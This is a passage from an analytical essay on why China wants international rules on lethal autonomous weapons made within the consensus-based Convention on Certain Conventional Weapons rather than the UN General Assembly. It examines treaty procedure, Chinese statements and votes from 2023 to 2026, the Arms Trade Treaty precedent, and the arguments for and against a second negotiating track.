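# China's insistence on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the forum for autonomous weapons rules

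## How rules are made in the CCW and in the General Assembly

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (autonomous weapons) select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. China wants states to write the international rules on them inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. Most states have also taken the matter to the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote.

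### The convention and its protocols

The CCW, which China now prefers to the General Assembly as a forum, was negotiated at a conference that the Assembly called for. In the 1970s, governments met in conferences convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but could not agree on rules for particular inhumane weapons, as Rosert recounts in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021). The Assembly then requested a separate conference in resolutions of 1977 and 1978, and delegates adopted the convention in Geneva on 10 October 1980.

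The treaty register lists 128 parties to the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW). About a third of the UN's 193 members are not parties, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and North Korea.

The convention is a framework that itself restricts very little. The restrictions are in its protocols, each a separate binding agreement on one kind of weapon. The first three, from 1980, cover fragments undetectable by X-ray, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A fourth, in 1995, banned lasers designed to blind. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites that ban as evidence that states can act before a weapon spreads. The parties added the fifth, on explosives left behind by wars, in 2003 and have not added another since.

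Under the United Nations' text of the convention (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols. It can accept others later but doesn't have to. A protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it, and it binds only the states that have accepted it.

These terms help to explain why the major military powers take part. China ratified in April 1982, two months before the Soviet Union. India followed in 1984, and Israel and the United States in March 1995. The preamble stresses the wish for all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States", and the convention is designed to require little of those that do. The United States accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in January 2009, almost fourteen years after it joined, and Israel has accepted just two of the original three protocols. The convention also doesn't provide for inspections.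 When China signed in 1981, it complained that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the convention's binding force. Consensus is another attraction, because the other parties can't adopt a protocol over a state's objection. Even Rosert, who wants the parties to replace consensus with voting, grants that it makes participation more attractive and compliance more likely.

A veto in the CCW lets a party keep a protocol from being adopted at all, so that it cannot become the standard by which other governments judge that party's weapons. The party does not need a veto to stay free of new obligations, because it can decline any protocol it dislikes.

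### Is consensus a written rule?

In UN usage, consensus means that nobody formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, distinguishes it from unanimity. A state can dislike parts of a text but let it pass and put its reservations on the record. The paper also notes that when one delegation objects in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that works by consensus, others who share its view can "hide behind" it. The same can happen in the CCW, which makes it hard to tell what a silent delegation's position is.

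Diplomats commonly treat consensus as the CCW's rule, but the word does not appear in the convention. Under Article 8, a conference may agree on new protocols but must adopt them "in the same manner" as the convention itself. The Review Conference, which normally meets every five years and can set new mandates, has its own rules of procedure, but they add almost nothing. Under rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8", with no mention of consensus or any majority. The parties reused these rules in 2011, and Rosert described rule 34 in the same terms ten years later.

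According to Rosert, the delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, although the result looks like consensus. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, gave a compatible account on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011). He wrote that states opposed to a strict consensus rule allowed the convention's adoption because they had few objections to its terms, but reserved their position on the principle of consensus.

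Caughley holds that a new protocol requires consensus but that lesser decisions, such as which of two competing drafts to work from, arguably do not. Rosert goes further. She cites a 1995 opinion of the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which held that a procedure that had arisen without a decision set no rule for later votes and that the conference was free to choose another. She treats that choice as a procedural decision and points to rule 18, under which a majority of the participating parties makes a quorum. The quorum rule is weak support for her view, because it sets how many parties must be present without settling how many must agree.

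The provisions on changing the rules do not settle the question either. The conference can amend the rules by "a decision of the Conference", which again depends on rule 34. Rule 20 may offer a way around this. If a delegation challenges a ruling by the conference's president, the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. If the president ruled that a vote was in order and the conference could act only by consensus, the objectors could not overrule the president without everyone else's consent. This is an interpretation of the text, and a president who relied on it would risk driving out the states whose membership the preamble emphasizes.

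Caughley's reading seems the safer one for a new protocol. The phrase "in the same manner" must refer to some procedure, and the only one used in 1980 was adoption without a vote. The text leaves room for votes on mandates and procedural questions, but in practice the parties have applied consensus to small matters too. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) describes how opponents blocked an Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Three years later, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the others restricted the participation of observers. The parties ended up meeting informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

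### The procedural option in Article 8

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, has looked for a way around a blocked Review Conference. Three months before the seventh one met in November 2026, its paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) pointed to a "procedural option" in the opening part of Article 8. Any party may send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views and, if a majority agrees (now 65 of the 128), must promptly convene a conference open to every state.

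The treaty text supports this. The number of parties needed is also within reach. By the coalition's count, 66 parties, one more than required, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then under discussion in Geneva. But being ready to negotiate is a weaker commitment than backing a conference that the United States and Russia oppose, so the count may overstate support for the proposal.

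The coalition's account covers only the steps up to the opening of the conference. Adopting a protocol is harder, because it must be done in the same manner as for the convention itself, which reopens the dispute over how the convention was adopted in 1980. A majority can start such a conference, but it is unsettled whether a majority could adopt a protocol over an objection, and on Caughley's reading it could not.

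### The expert group

The parties to the CCW began informal expert talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, and every party may attend.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group the mandate it worked under until the 2026 Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the parties' annual meeting, the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". Elements are components such as a description of the weapons or a list of prohibitions. The instrument could be a protocol, which binds the states that join it, or a non-binding declaration or set of guidelines. Because the mandate left this open, governments that wanted a treaty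 could work on the same text as governments that did not want one.

The group had ten days of meetings a year and was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but it needed both of its 2026 sessions, one in March and one from late August to early September. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the group agreed on a set of elements in September.

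The expert group's written mandate requires consensus on both the elements and the group's report, so a majority cannot rely on the ambiguities of Article 8 to proceed without it. To work any other way, the group would first need a different mandate from the parties, who customarily adopt mandates by consensus.

### The General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Drafts on weapons go first to its First Committee, on which every member also sits, and then to the full Assembly. Most drafts pass by a simple majority of those voting for or against, but questions the Assembly regards as important require two-thirds. Abstentions do not count. Voting is routine in the First Committee. At the 2025 session, its members voted on 49 of the 63 drafts they adopted and held another 160 votes on single paragraphs, by Ebo and Prizeman's count. States can also make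 an explanation of vote, a short statement on the record of their reasons for voting as they did.

General Assembly resolutions are usually recommendations under Article 10 of the UN Charter, so states are not obliged to follow them, even if they voted in favour. Wording adopted by vote also tends to carry less weight afterwards. Diplomats like to reuse "agreed language" from earlier texts without renegotiating it, but Ebo and Prizeman observe that they are less likely to do this with wording that was adopted by vote.

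Although the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, it can use them to request a report from the Secretary-General or to open consultations in New York, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2025. It can also adopt a treaty text that stalled elsewhere. In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament could not reach consensus on the treaty banning nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against. Australia insisted that the circumstances were exceptional and should set no precedent, and Russia wrote to the Assembly's president to say the same. States used the route again in 2013 for the Arms Trade Treaty.

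The Assembly can also call a new treaty conference. Its resolution on a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons did not specify how decisions would be taken, so the Assembly's own rules applied, and the conference then adopted rules that expressly allowed voting. In 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations, and the treaty binds only the states that join it.

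### One draft in both forums

Suppose 160 states favour a draft that would launch negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, and five states, all parties to the CCW, oppose it.

In the CCW the chair asks whether anyone objects, and an objection from just one of the five is enough to defeat the draft. The 160 can then give up or rewrite the draft until all five accept it, perhaps by changing "negotiations" to "discussions" or a protocol to voluntary guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, identifies these as the preferences of the United States and Russia. If the rewriting succeeds, the five join the agreement, but the text is weaker.

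In the General Assembly, the same draft passes the First Committee by 160 votes to 5 and then the full Assembly. If the majority uses the resolution to urge the CCW to negotiate, any of the five can still block a treaty there. If it instead convenes a separate conference, that conference can meet without the five and adopt a treaty by vote. They can stay out of that treaty, as they could have stayed out of a CCW protocol, but they cannot prevent its creation.

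The Article 8 route lies between the two. Once 65 parties agree, the conference opens even if the five oppose it. The five can still attend and object when the finished protocol comes up for adoption. The president must then either accept the objection or test whether the conference can adopt the protocol by vote, which remains unresolved.

Løvold reports that on 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so it could not block anything at the Review Conference the following month. At an Article 8 conference, where every state present participates fully, it could have the same veto as the other four if adoption required consensus.

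## What China has said and how it has voted

China called for a treaty on autonomous weapons inside the CCW well before the General Assembly took up the subject. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, it supported a binding protocol on their use, modelled on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In April 2018 it told the expert group it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. The ban would have left states free to develop them, and China defined such weapons narrowly.

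At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of artificial intelligence, a much wider subject than autonomous weapons. In it, China asked governments, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage. China has kept referring to the paper since and has reused some of its wording in later statements.

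### The first General Assembly vote, in 2023

Austria brought a modest draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in October 2023. It called for the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report to the Assembly a year later. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* (2023), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, notes that the Secretary-General would also invite views from the ICRC, campaign groups, scientists and industry. The draft acknowledged the expert group's continuing work.

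The committee adopted the draft resolution on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China abstained, along with Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and China abstained again.

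In its explanation of vote in the committee, China said that the CCW was the proper venue and that new discussions in the General Assembly would harm the process already under way in the CCW. It also objected that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", which it regards as different concepts. The Chinese delegate, Zhang Junjie, didn't say how a report on governments' views would harm the expert group. The United States and Australia expected the report to help the group.

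Zhang added that many countries shared China's view of the forum, and other delegations' statements support this. At the same meeting the United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate", while Australia, Japan and Poland described either the CCW or its expert group as the most appropriate forum. South Korea wanted the expert group to remain the central forum. Nine days earlier, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023), the European Union had told the committee that the CCW was "the relevant forum" and that the EU expected results from it.

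Russia, which also wanted to keep the subject in the expert group, voted against the draft. But the United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea voted for it. The United States and Australia supported it even though they opposed any parallel process, and Poland was satisfied that the text tied the subject to the expert group. A preference for the CCW therefore doesn't alone explain China's abstention. Either China saw a greater risk to the Geneva talks than these governments did, or its objection to the terminology was a large part of its reason for abstaining.

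The second objection matters in practice because, without the word "lethal", rules could cover systems that attack only equipment, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Austria's draft kept the word in its title but dropped it from several paragraphs, including the one affirming that international law applies to these weapons.

The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs. China voted for only one of them, which noted the serious humanitarian, legal, security and ethical challenges that new military technologies raise. It abstained on the other ten, including the one requesting the report and the one putting autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. South Africa abstained only on the request for the report, citing the integrity of the expert group's process and the cost, and then voted for the resolution as a whole. China's broader abstentions suggest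 that the report was not its only difficulty.

China has sometimes voted in support of agreements made outside consensus forums. At the same meeting, it voted for resolutions supporting the conventions against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW and which China has not joined. Brazil abstained on the cluster munitions text and complained that those negotiations had run in parallel to the CCW. China also voted for a resolution on the Arms Trade Treaty, which it joined in 2020 after abstaining when the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote in 2013. These votes suggest that China doesn't reject every treaty made without consensus. They are weak evidence of how it would treat a new process, though, because supporting an existing treaty commits a non-member to little.

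### What changed in China's wording

China has repeated its position on the forum every year since. In October 2024, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) used the same phrase.

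China has consistently supported negotiating a binding treaty, but not yet. In 2023 it supported doing so "when the conditions are right", in 2024 "when conditions are ripe" and in 2025 "when the conditions are mature". The differences in wording are probably insignificant, since all three could be translations of the same Chinese phrase. The UN translated the 2023 explanation from Chinese, and the ministry published its own English versions of the other two statements. The change from "proper venue" to "most appropriate forum" may also be due to translation.

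Some other differences are harder to put down to translation:

| | What China said about a binding instrument | What states should agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Supports negotiating one to prohibit fully autonomous weapons systems | Several issues, such as the definition of the weapons' characteristics |
| 2024 | "Necessary to negotiate and reach" one, with no mention of what it would prohibit | Definition, characterisation and scope, "as soon as possible" |
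| 2025 | Supports negotiating one, with no mention of what it would prohibit | "Working characterisations" and the scope of regulation |

After 2023, China stopped naming what the instrument would prohibit, which made its support for a treaty vaguer. In 2025 it also stopped saying that a treaty was necessary. Over the same period, however, it went from demanding a definition of the weapons to demanding a working characterisation, the expert group's term for a provisional description. This is easier to agree on than a definition, so the change brought China closer to what the group was doing. These are changes to single phrases in short statements that also cover landmines, small arms and the arms trade, and they may not reflect a decision in Beijing to change policy.

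China hasn't said what would make the conditions mature, beyond agreement on these terms, or who should judge. In practice, the CCW's custom of deciding by consensus lets China, like every other party, judge that for itself.

The statements also contain general appeals similar to those in the 2021 position paper. In 2024 China asked governments to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and to keep weapons under human control. In 2025 it asked them to show restraint in developing AI weapons.

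### The working paper of November 2025

China set out its view of the CCW as a whole in a two-page paper, *Working paper* (2025), for the parties' annual meeting of 12 to 14 November 2025. The paper is dated 27 November, almost two weeks after the meeting closed. According to a note on it, China submitted it late to include the most recent information.

In the paper, China again calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons. It supports further talks in the expert group "in accordance with its mandate" and wants substantive progress as soon as possible. It also asks the parties to use the 2026 Review Conference to "decide on the way forward", but doesn't say what they should decide.

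One of its three proposals is headed "adhering to consensus-building". Under that heading, China supports the equal participation of all states in CCW discussions, the exchange of information on policy and law enforcement, and help for countries affected by mines. China does not discuss autonomous weapons there, or how the parties should take decisions. The heading shows that China values consensus in the CCW, but it is weak evidence that China would insist on unanimity for every step.

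The paper doesn't mention a binding instrument. China had supported one in New York only a month earlier, so it probably hadn't changed its mind. The omission is still a little surprising, because the expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument. China describes the CCW as a place for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations", a more modest task.

In October 2025 China told the First Committee that all countries have an equal right to take part in conventional arms control and that the UN should be its main channel. These principles are awkward for China because a supporter of the General Assembly could use them to argue for moving the talks to New York, where every UN member has a seat. In the working paper, China encourages states outside the CCW to join it "at an early date". Singapore joined in 2024 and told the First Committee the following year that the expert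 group was the appropriate forum.

### How far the resolutions opened a second track

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The vote counts below are listed as in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained both times |
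| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not against |
| 80/57 (2025) | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Not identifiable from the totals |
| Draft L.37 (2026) | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | After October 2026 | Not against |

China's abstentions in 2023 are not a safe guide to its later votes, because the requests changed. In 2024 the three votes against came from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, so China voted in favour, abstained or didn't vote. Løvold's list of the five opponents in October 2026 doesn't include China either, so the same three possibilities remain for that vote.

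*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, gives the 2025 totals but doesn't break them down by country. It lists the United States, Iran and Russia as having requested the votes that year. China didn't request one on autonomous weapons, although it did on a draft about nuclear disarmament at the same session. China explained its vote on autonomous weapons, which may indicate a reservation, but governments that vote in favour often explain their votes too.

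The committee held 11 votes on separate paragraphs in 2025, and in five of them no country, including China, voted against the paragraph. One of those five paragraphs, in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international law applies to "autonomous weapons systems", again without the word "lethal". China had objected to that wording two years earlier.

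China's other complaint, that the Assembly was starting a rival process, is more accurate for some resolutions than others. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report and did not authorise negotiations. But it also put the subject on its agenda for the next year, and some supporters said they wanted a wider forum. Indonesia, which is not a party to the CCW, welcomed a dialogue that included states outside the convention. Egypt, also a non-party, wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members, to take up the subject as well. Pakistan voted in favour too, but thought that other UN bodies should complement the CCW without duplicating it, and that the rules should be a new CCW protocol.

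The 2024 resolution came closest to creating a second forum alongside the CCW. The consultations it called for took place in New York in May 2025 and were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW, but they were informal and participants had no mandate to draft or adopt rules. Malaysia, which is not a party to the CCW, welcomed the consultations in the First Committee that October, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

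Russia complained that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions at the May consultations, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). It was opposing a different resolution at the time, a proposal by the Netherlands and South Korea for three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. If Russia was right, the consultations were hardly a serious rival to the expert group, but Russia had an interest in playing them down because it opposes any move away from the CCW.

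China did not mention the New York consultations in its First Committee statement of October 2025 or its working paper of November. In each, it welcomed only the expert group's work. The omission fits China's preference for the CCW but doesn't show whether China thought the consultations had done any harm.

In 2025 the General Assembly turned its attention back to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises the new text as a call on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Apart from the reference to negotiations, this was largely the task the expert group already had. The resolution put pressure on the CCW while keeping the subject there.

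The 2026 draft goes further by calling for negotiations, but it keeps to the same forum, so China's 2023 complaint about new discussions in the General Assembly is a weak objection to it. The remaining disagreement is about timing. China has said since 2023 that it supports negotiating a binding instrument once the conditions are mature, while by 29 October 2026, 163 governments were ready to tell the CCW to start negotiating.

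## The arguments for and against keeping the rules in the CCW

In its statements on autonomous weapons, China explains its preference for the CCW in only a sentence or two. A fuller argument emerges from combining these with what China said about an earlier treaty and with the speeches of governments that reach the same conclusion, above all Russia's. It has four premises:

1. Rules on a weapon matter only if the states that have the weapon accept them.
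2. Those states accept only rules they have agreed to.
3. The CCW has the right expertise and balances military needs against humanitarian concerns.
4. A second set of talks elsewhere divides the work and weakens the first.

China came closest to stating the first two premises in April 2013, when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote. Xinhua's *ATT should be reached through consensus* (2013) quotes the Chinese delegate, Wang Min, as saying that only consensus could "ensure the universal support and effective implementation of the treaty". His claim is milder than the premises, because a treaty can be worth having without universal support.

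The third premise comes mostly from other governments. Russia called the CCW "the only optimal" forum in an explanation of vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It said that the expert group included all the key states and struck the best balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests. China asked for a similar balance in 2025, but for conventional arms in general. The United States made the point about expertise, telling the First Committee in 2023 that the CCW drew on diplomatic, military, legal, technical and policy experts. China and Russia both state the fourth premise.

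The first two premises would support any forum in which the military powers take part and can object, and the General Assembly could create one. The case for the CCW in particular depends on the other two premises.

### Rules without the military powers

A ban that China, Russia and the United States ignored would not affect many of the most capable autonomous weapons. Campaigners would still prefer one to no treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and urged those willing to go ahead without the rest, to protect "key norms and principles". Campaigners hope a treaty would also change the conduct of states outside it, which would have fewer suppliers and partners and face more criticism.

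The conventions banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are the obvious precedents. China has joined neither. India, which is also outside the mine ban, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee in November 2023 that it was observing a moratorium on exporting and transferring anti-personnel mines and that it regularly attended the treaty's meetings as an observer. This suggests that the ban influenced India, although India didn't give it as the reason. Egypt, another non-member, said its own moratorium dated to the 1980s, long before the ban.

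India also told the committee that it had stopped producing undetectable mines, as the CCW's amended protocol on mines requires. This supports China's side, since a weaker rule changed what India produced because India had accepted it.

Countries that haven't joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rarely vote against them in the UN General Assembly. In 2023, the resolution supporting the mine ban passed by 161 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions, and the one supporting the cluster munitions ban passed by 139 to 1, with 35 abstentions. Russia cast the only vote against each, and the United States abstained on both.

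War has since strained the mine ban. Ukraine, a member, announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025 while fighting Russia, which is not a member. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that Ukraine remains bound until the war ends, because a member cannot leave during an armed conflict. Whatever the legal position, a government at war has an obvious reason to resent a ban that its enemy never accepted. Ukraine's case is probably the best evidence for the first premise.

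Autonomous weapons may also be a harder case than mines. Outsiders can find and identify a mine, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Criticism of non-members would be less effective if nobody could show that their weapons were operating autonomously.

So rules can matter even if the military powers reject them, but they probably matter a good deal more if those powers accept them. Even this weaker claim is a problem for the CCW, because Iran is not a party to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names Iran, along with China, India, Israel and Türkiye, as a heavy investor in military AI and autonomous weapons. In 2023 Iran told the First Committee that the expert group should focus on the convention's members and not try to broaden its reach. If states accept only rules they have agreed to, Iran would have no more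 reason to accept a CCW protocol than Russia would have to accept a General Assembly treaty.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty is a test of whether a major power will accept rules that other governments adopted without its agreement. The treaty covers conventional arms from warships to small arms. Exporters must assess whether a buyer could use the arms to seriously violate humanitarian or human rights law, and must refuse a sale if they know the arms would be used for genocide or war crimes.

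Negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty failed in July 2012 after several governments, including the United States, asked for more time. Oxfam's *UN Diplomats agree to conclude Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2013* reports that governments then voted to hold a final conference in March 2013, which had to agree on the text by consensus. They added a proviso that if the conference failed, the treaty would stay on the General Assembly's agenda so that the Assembly could vote on it.

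The conference failed, and a week later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against it.

China abstained. Wang said China had supported the negotiations all along but was "not in favor of pushing through" an arms control treaty in the Assembly. He also worried about a "possible negative precedent" for later negotiations. Xinhua's report doesn't mention any objection to a particular article, only Wang's statement that the resolution didn't address China's concerns.

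China joined the Arms Trade Treaty seven years later, depositing its instrument of accession on 6 July 2020 and becoming a party on 4 October. *China joins the ATT* (Control Arms, 2020) counts it as the 107th party. China had been the world's fifth-largest arms exporter between 2014 and 2018. Its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said it joined because it attached great importance to the problems that illicit arms transfers cause and supported the treaty's purposes and goals (Xinhua, 2020).

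In August 2020 China addressed the members of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) for the first time as a member itself. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the People's Republic of China to the Sixth Conference* (2020) presents China's accession as proof of its commitment to multilateralism and credits China with "important contributions to the conclusion of the ATT". It doesn't mention that China abstained in the vote on the treaty. China also urged more countries to join, and in October 2025 it listed both the ATT and the CCW among the binding agreements whose obligations it "strictly fulfills".

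China therefore accepted, and now promotes, a treaty that the Assembly adopted in a way China opposed. States that support a treaty when it is adopted may also fail to join it. The United States praised the treaty in 2013 and signed it, but told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China condemns ‘bullying’ as it joins UN arms trade treaty*.

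China's decision to join the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't mean it would eventually join an autonomous weapons treaty made the same way. China told the other members in 2020 that its export controls already met the Arms Trade Treaty's requirements, so joining changed little. A ban on autonomous weapons could require China to give up systems it is developing. China may also have joined the Arms Trade Treaty partly to contrast itself with the United States, although it didn't say so. It joined a year after the United States announced that it would revoke its signature, and in its August statement it criticised "some country" for doing so.

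The Arms Trade Treaty passed by majority vote, but negotiators, including China's, had sought consensus until the last week, and the conference's president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, called the final text a compromise. Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia, which abstained, complained that it favoured exporting states over importing ones. China, as a large exporter, had less to fear from the treaty than importing states did.

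The landmine and cluster munition treaties differ from the Arms Trade Treaty in two ways. Governments negotiated them outside the UN, which is one of Egypt's stated objections to both, and they ban weapons outright, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty regulates sales. China may have stayed out because of how the treaties were made or because of how they would restrict its armed forces, and three treaties are too few to show which. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would follow a procedure like the Arms Trade Treaty's, but if it banned weapons that China wanted, it would restrict China's armed forces more as the landmine treaty would.

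The 2013 vote left some resentment. Ten years later, Cuba still complained of a "premature vote" taken before the negotiations had finished. Russia still doesn't intend to join, because it says the treaty's standards are lower than its own. But opposition has softened. When the First Committee voted on a resolution supporting the treaty in 2023, no country voted against it, and Iran, North Korea and Syria abstained.

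### The cost of a veto

The second premise also assumes that waiting for agreement will eventually produce it. Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the lack of progress in Geneva and says that a handful of military powers have repeatedly used it to block treaty negotiations. At the November 2026 Review Conference, for instance, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

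China answers that states should accommodate each other. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025), it asked them to settle differences through consultation and "find the least common denominator in the spirit of consensus". The wording may be a slip in translation, since Chinese officials often speak of the "greatest common divisor" when they mean the widest possible agreement. On either reading, China regards the search for terms that everyone can accept as the purpose of the talks. Critics of the CCW use almost the same phrase as an accusation, because they think this search is why the talks produce so little.

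In the CCW, the states that have the weapons can weaken a protocol and then decline to join it. A weaker text could be worth accepting to bring those states in, but this argument for consensus would be stronger if they had to join after winning concessions.

### Expertise, balance and who takes part

The American point about expertise is true but doesn't require the talks to stay in Geneva. Governments could send the same lawyers and officers to New York. Moving would have a drawback, since delegates in the expert group have worked together for years, but governments would keep their expertise.

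Whether the CCW strikes a reasonable balance depends on what a government wants from it. In 2023 Russia told the First Committee that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and make fewer errors, that existing law was sufficient, and that it opposed any binding instrument on them. Russia can block such an instrument in the CCW, so the forum will seem balanced to Russia. China can't defend the CCW in quite the same way, because it says it eventually wants a binding instrument.

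Human Rights Watch argues that the talks have neglected ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons, and the danger that they will set off an arms race or make wars easier to start. The convention's scope explains some of this neglect. It applies to armed conflict, so a protocol would not normally cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime. Stop Killer Robots, which wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, adds that the expert group has not dealt with them and that the discussion increasingly focuses on compliance with existing law.

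Russia replies that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights law cannot be the "only sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. These two organisations want ethics and human rights to count alongside military and legal considerations, so Russia is answering a claim they don't make. Iran's objection is more procedural. It supports human rights in principle but thinks they belong in other UN bodies, which is partly why it abstained in 2023.

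China could make a better reply by dividing the subject. It could accept wide discussion of arms races and stability in New York and still want the specific rules on autonomous weapons made in the CCW. Shen (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, said that China supported the "due role" of the UN on military uses of AI, but China hasn't spelled out such a division. Russia rejects such a division, and told the First Committee in 2025 that the CCW's expert group was also the best place for the main questions about military AI.

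The other complaint is that a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW. Argentina voted for the 2023 resolution partly because it would bring in the views of countries that don't usually take part in the Geneva talks, although Argentina itself has proposed a CCW protocol. Russia answers that the expert group is already open to states outside the convention and to "various relevant international entities". But non-parties that attend cannot block a text as parties can, and some states have blocked observers at past CCW meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Russia's own objections in 2024 were mainly to civil society, so they contradict its claim about international entities more than its claim about states.

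### The effect of a second track

Russia has been the main proponent of the argument that talks elsewhere would damage the CCW. In 2023 it said that the General Assembly resolution would divide the discussion, and in 2024 it said that informal consultations in New York could undermine the expert group's efforts to bring governments closer together. China made a similar but briefer argument in 2023.

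Parallel talks in New York could damage the talks in Geneva. Small delegations can't staff two sets of meetings. Supporters of a treaty may compromise less in Geneva if they expect to win a vote in New York, and opponents may lose interest in a group whose work the General Assembly could replace. A second forum could also help the Geneva talks, because a state that might lose a vote elsewhere has a reason to settle. The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty worked under that threat in March 2013 and still failed to reach consensus, but the Assembly then adopted the treaty by vote.

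The expert group shows little sign of harm so far. In September 2025, four months after the New York consultations, 42 states told the group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so. Russia did not leave the group either. It condemned the consultations but promised in the same speech to continue its active participation in Geneva. The Assembly may have had nothing to do with the growth in support, but the predicted damage should have been visible by then. However, a separate treaty conference would be a much bigger test than informal consultations or a resolution addressed to the CCW.

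The stricter Mine Ban Treaty has existed alongside the CCW's rules on landmines for decades without displacing them. Cuba and India remain outside the ban but say they comply with the CCW rules. A sceptic could add that those rules gave both countries a respectable reason to stay out of the ban, but that is a problem for supporters of a new treaty, not for defenders of the CCW.

### China's own resolutions

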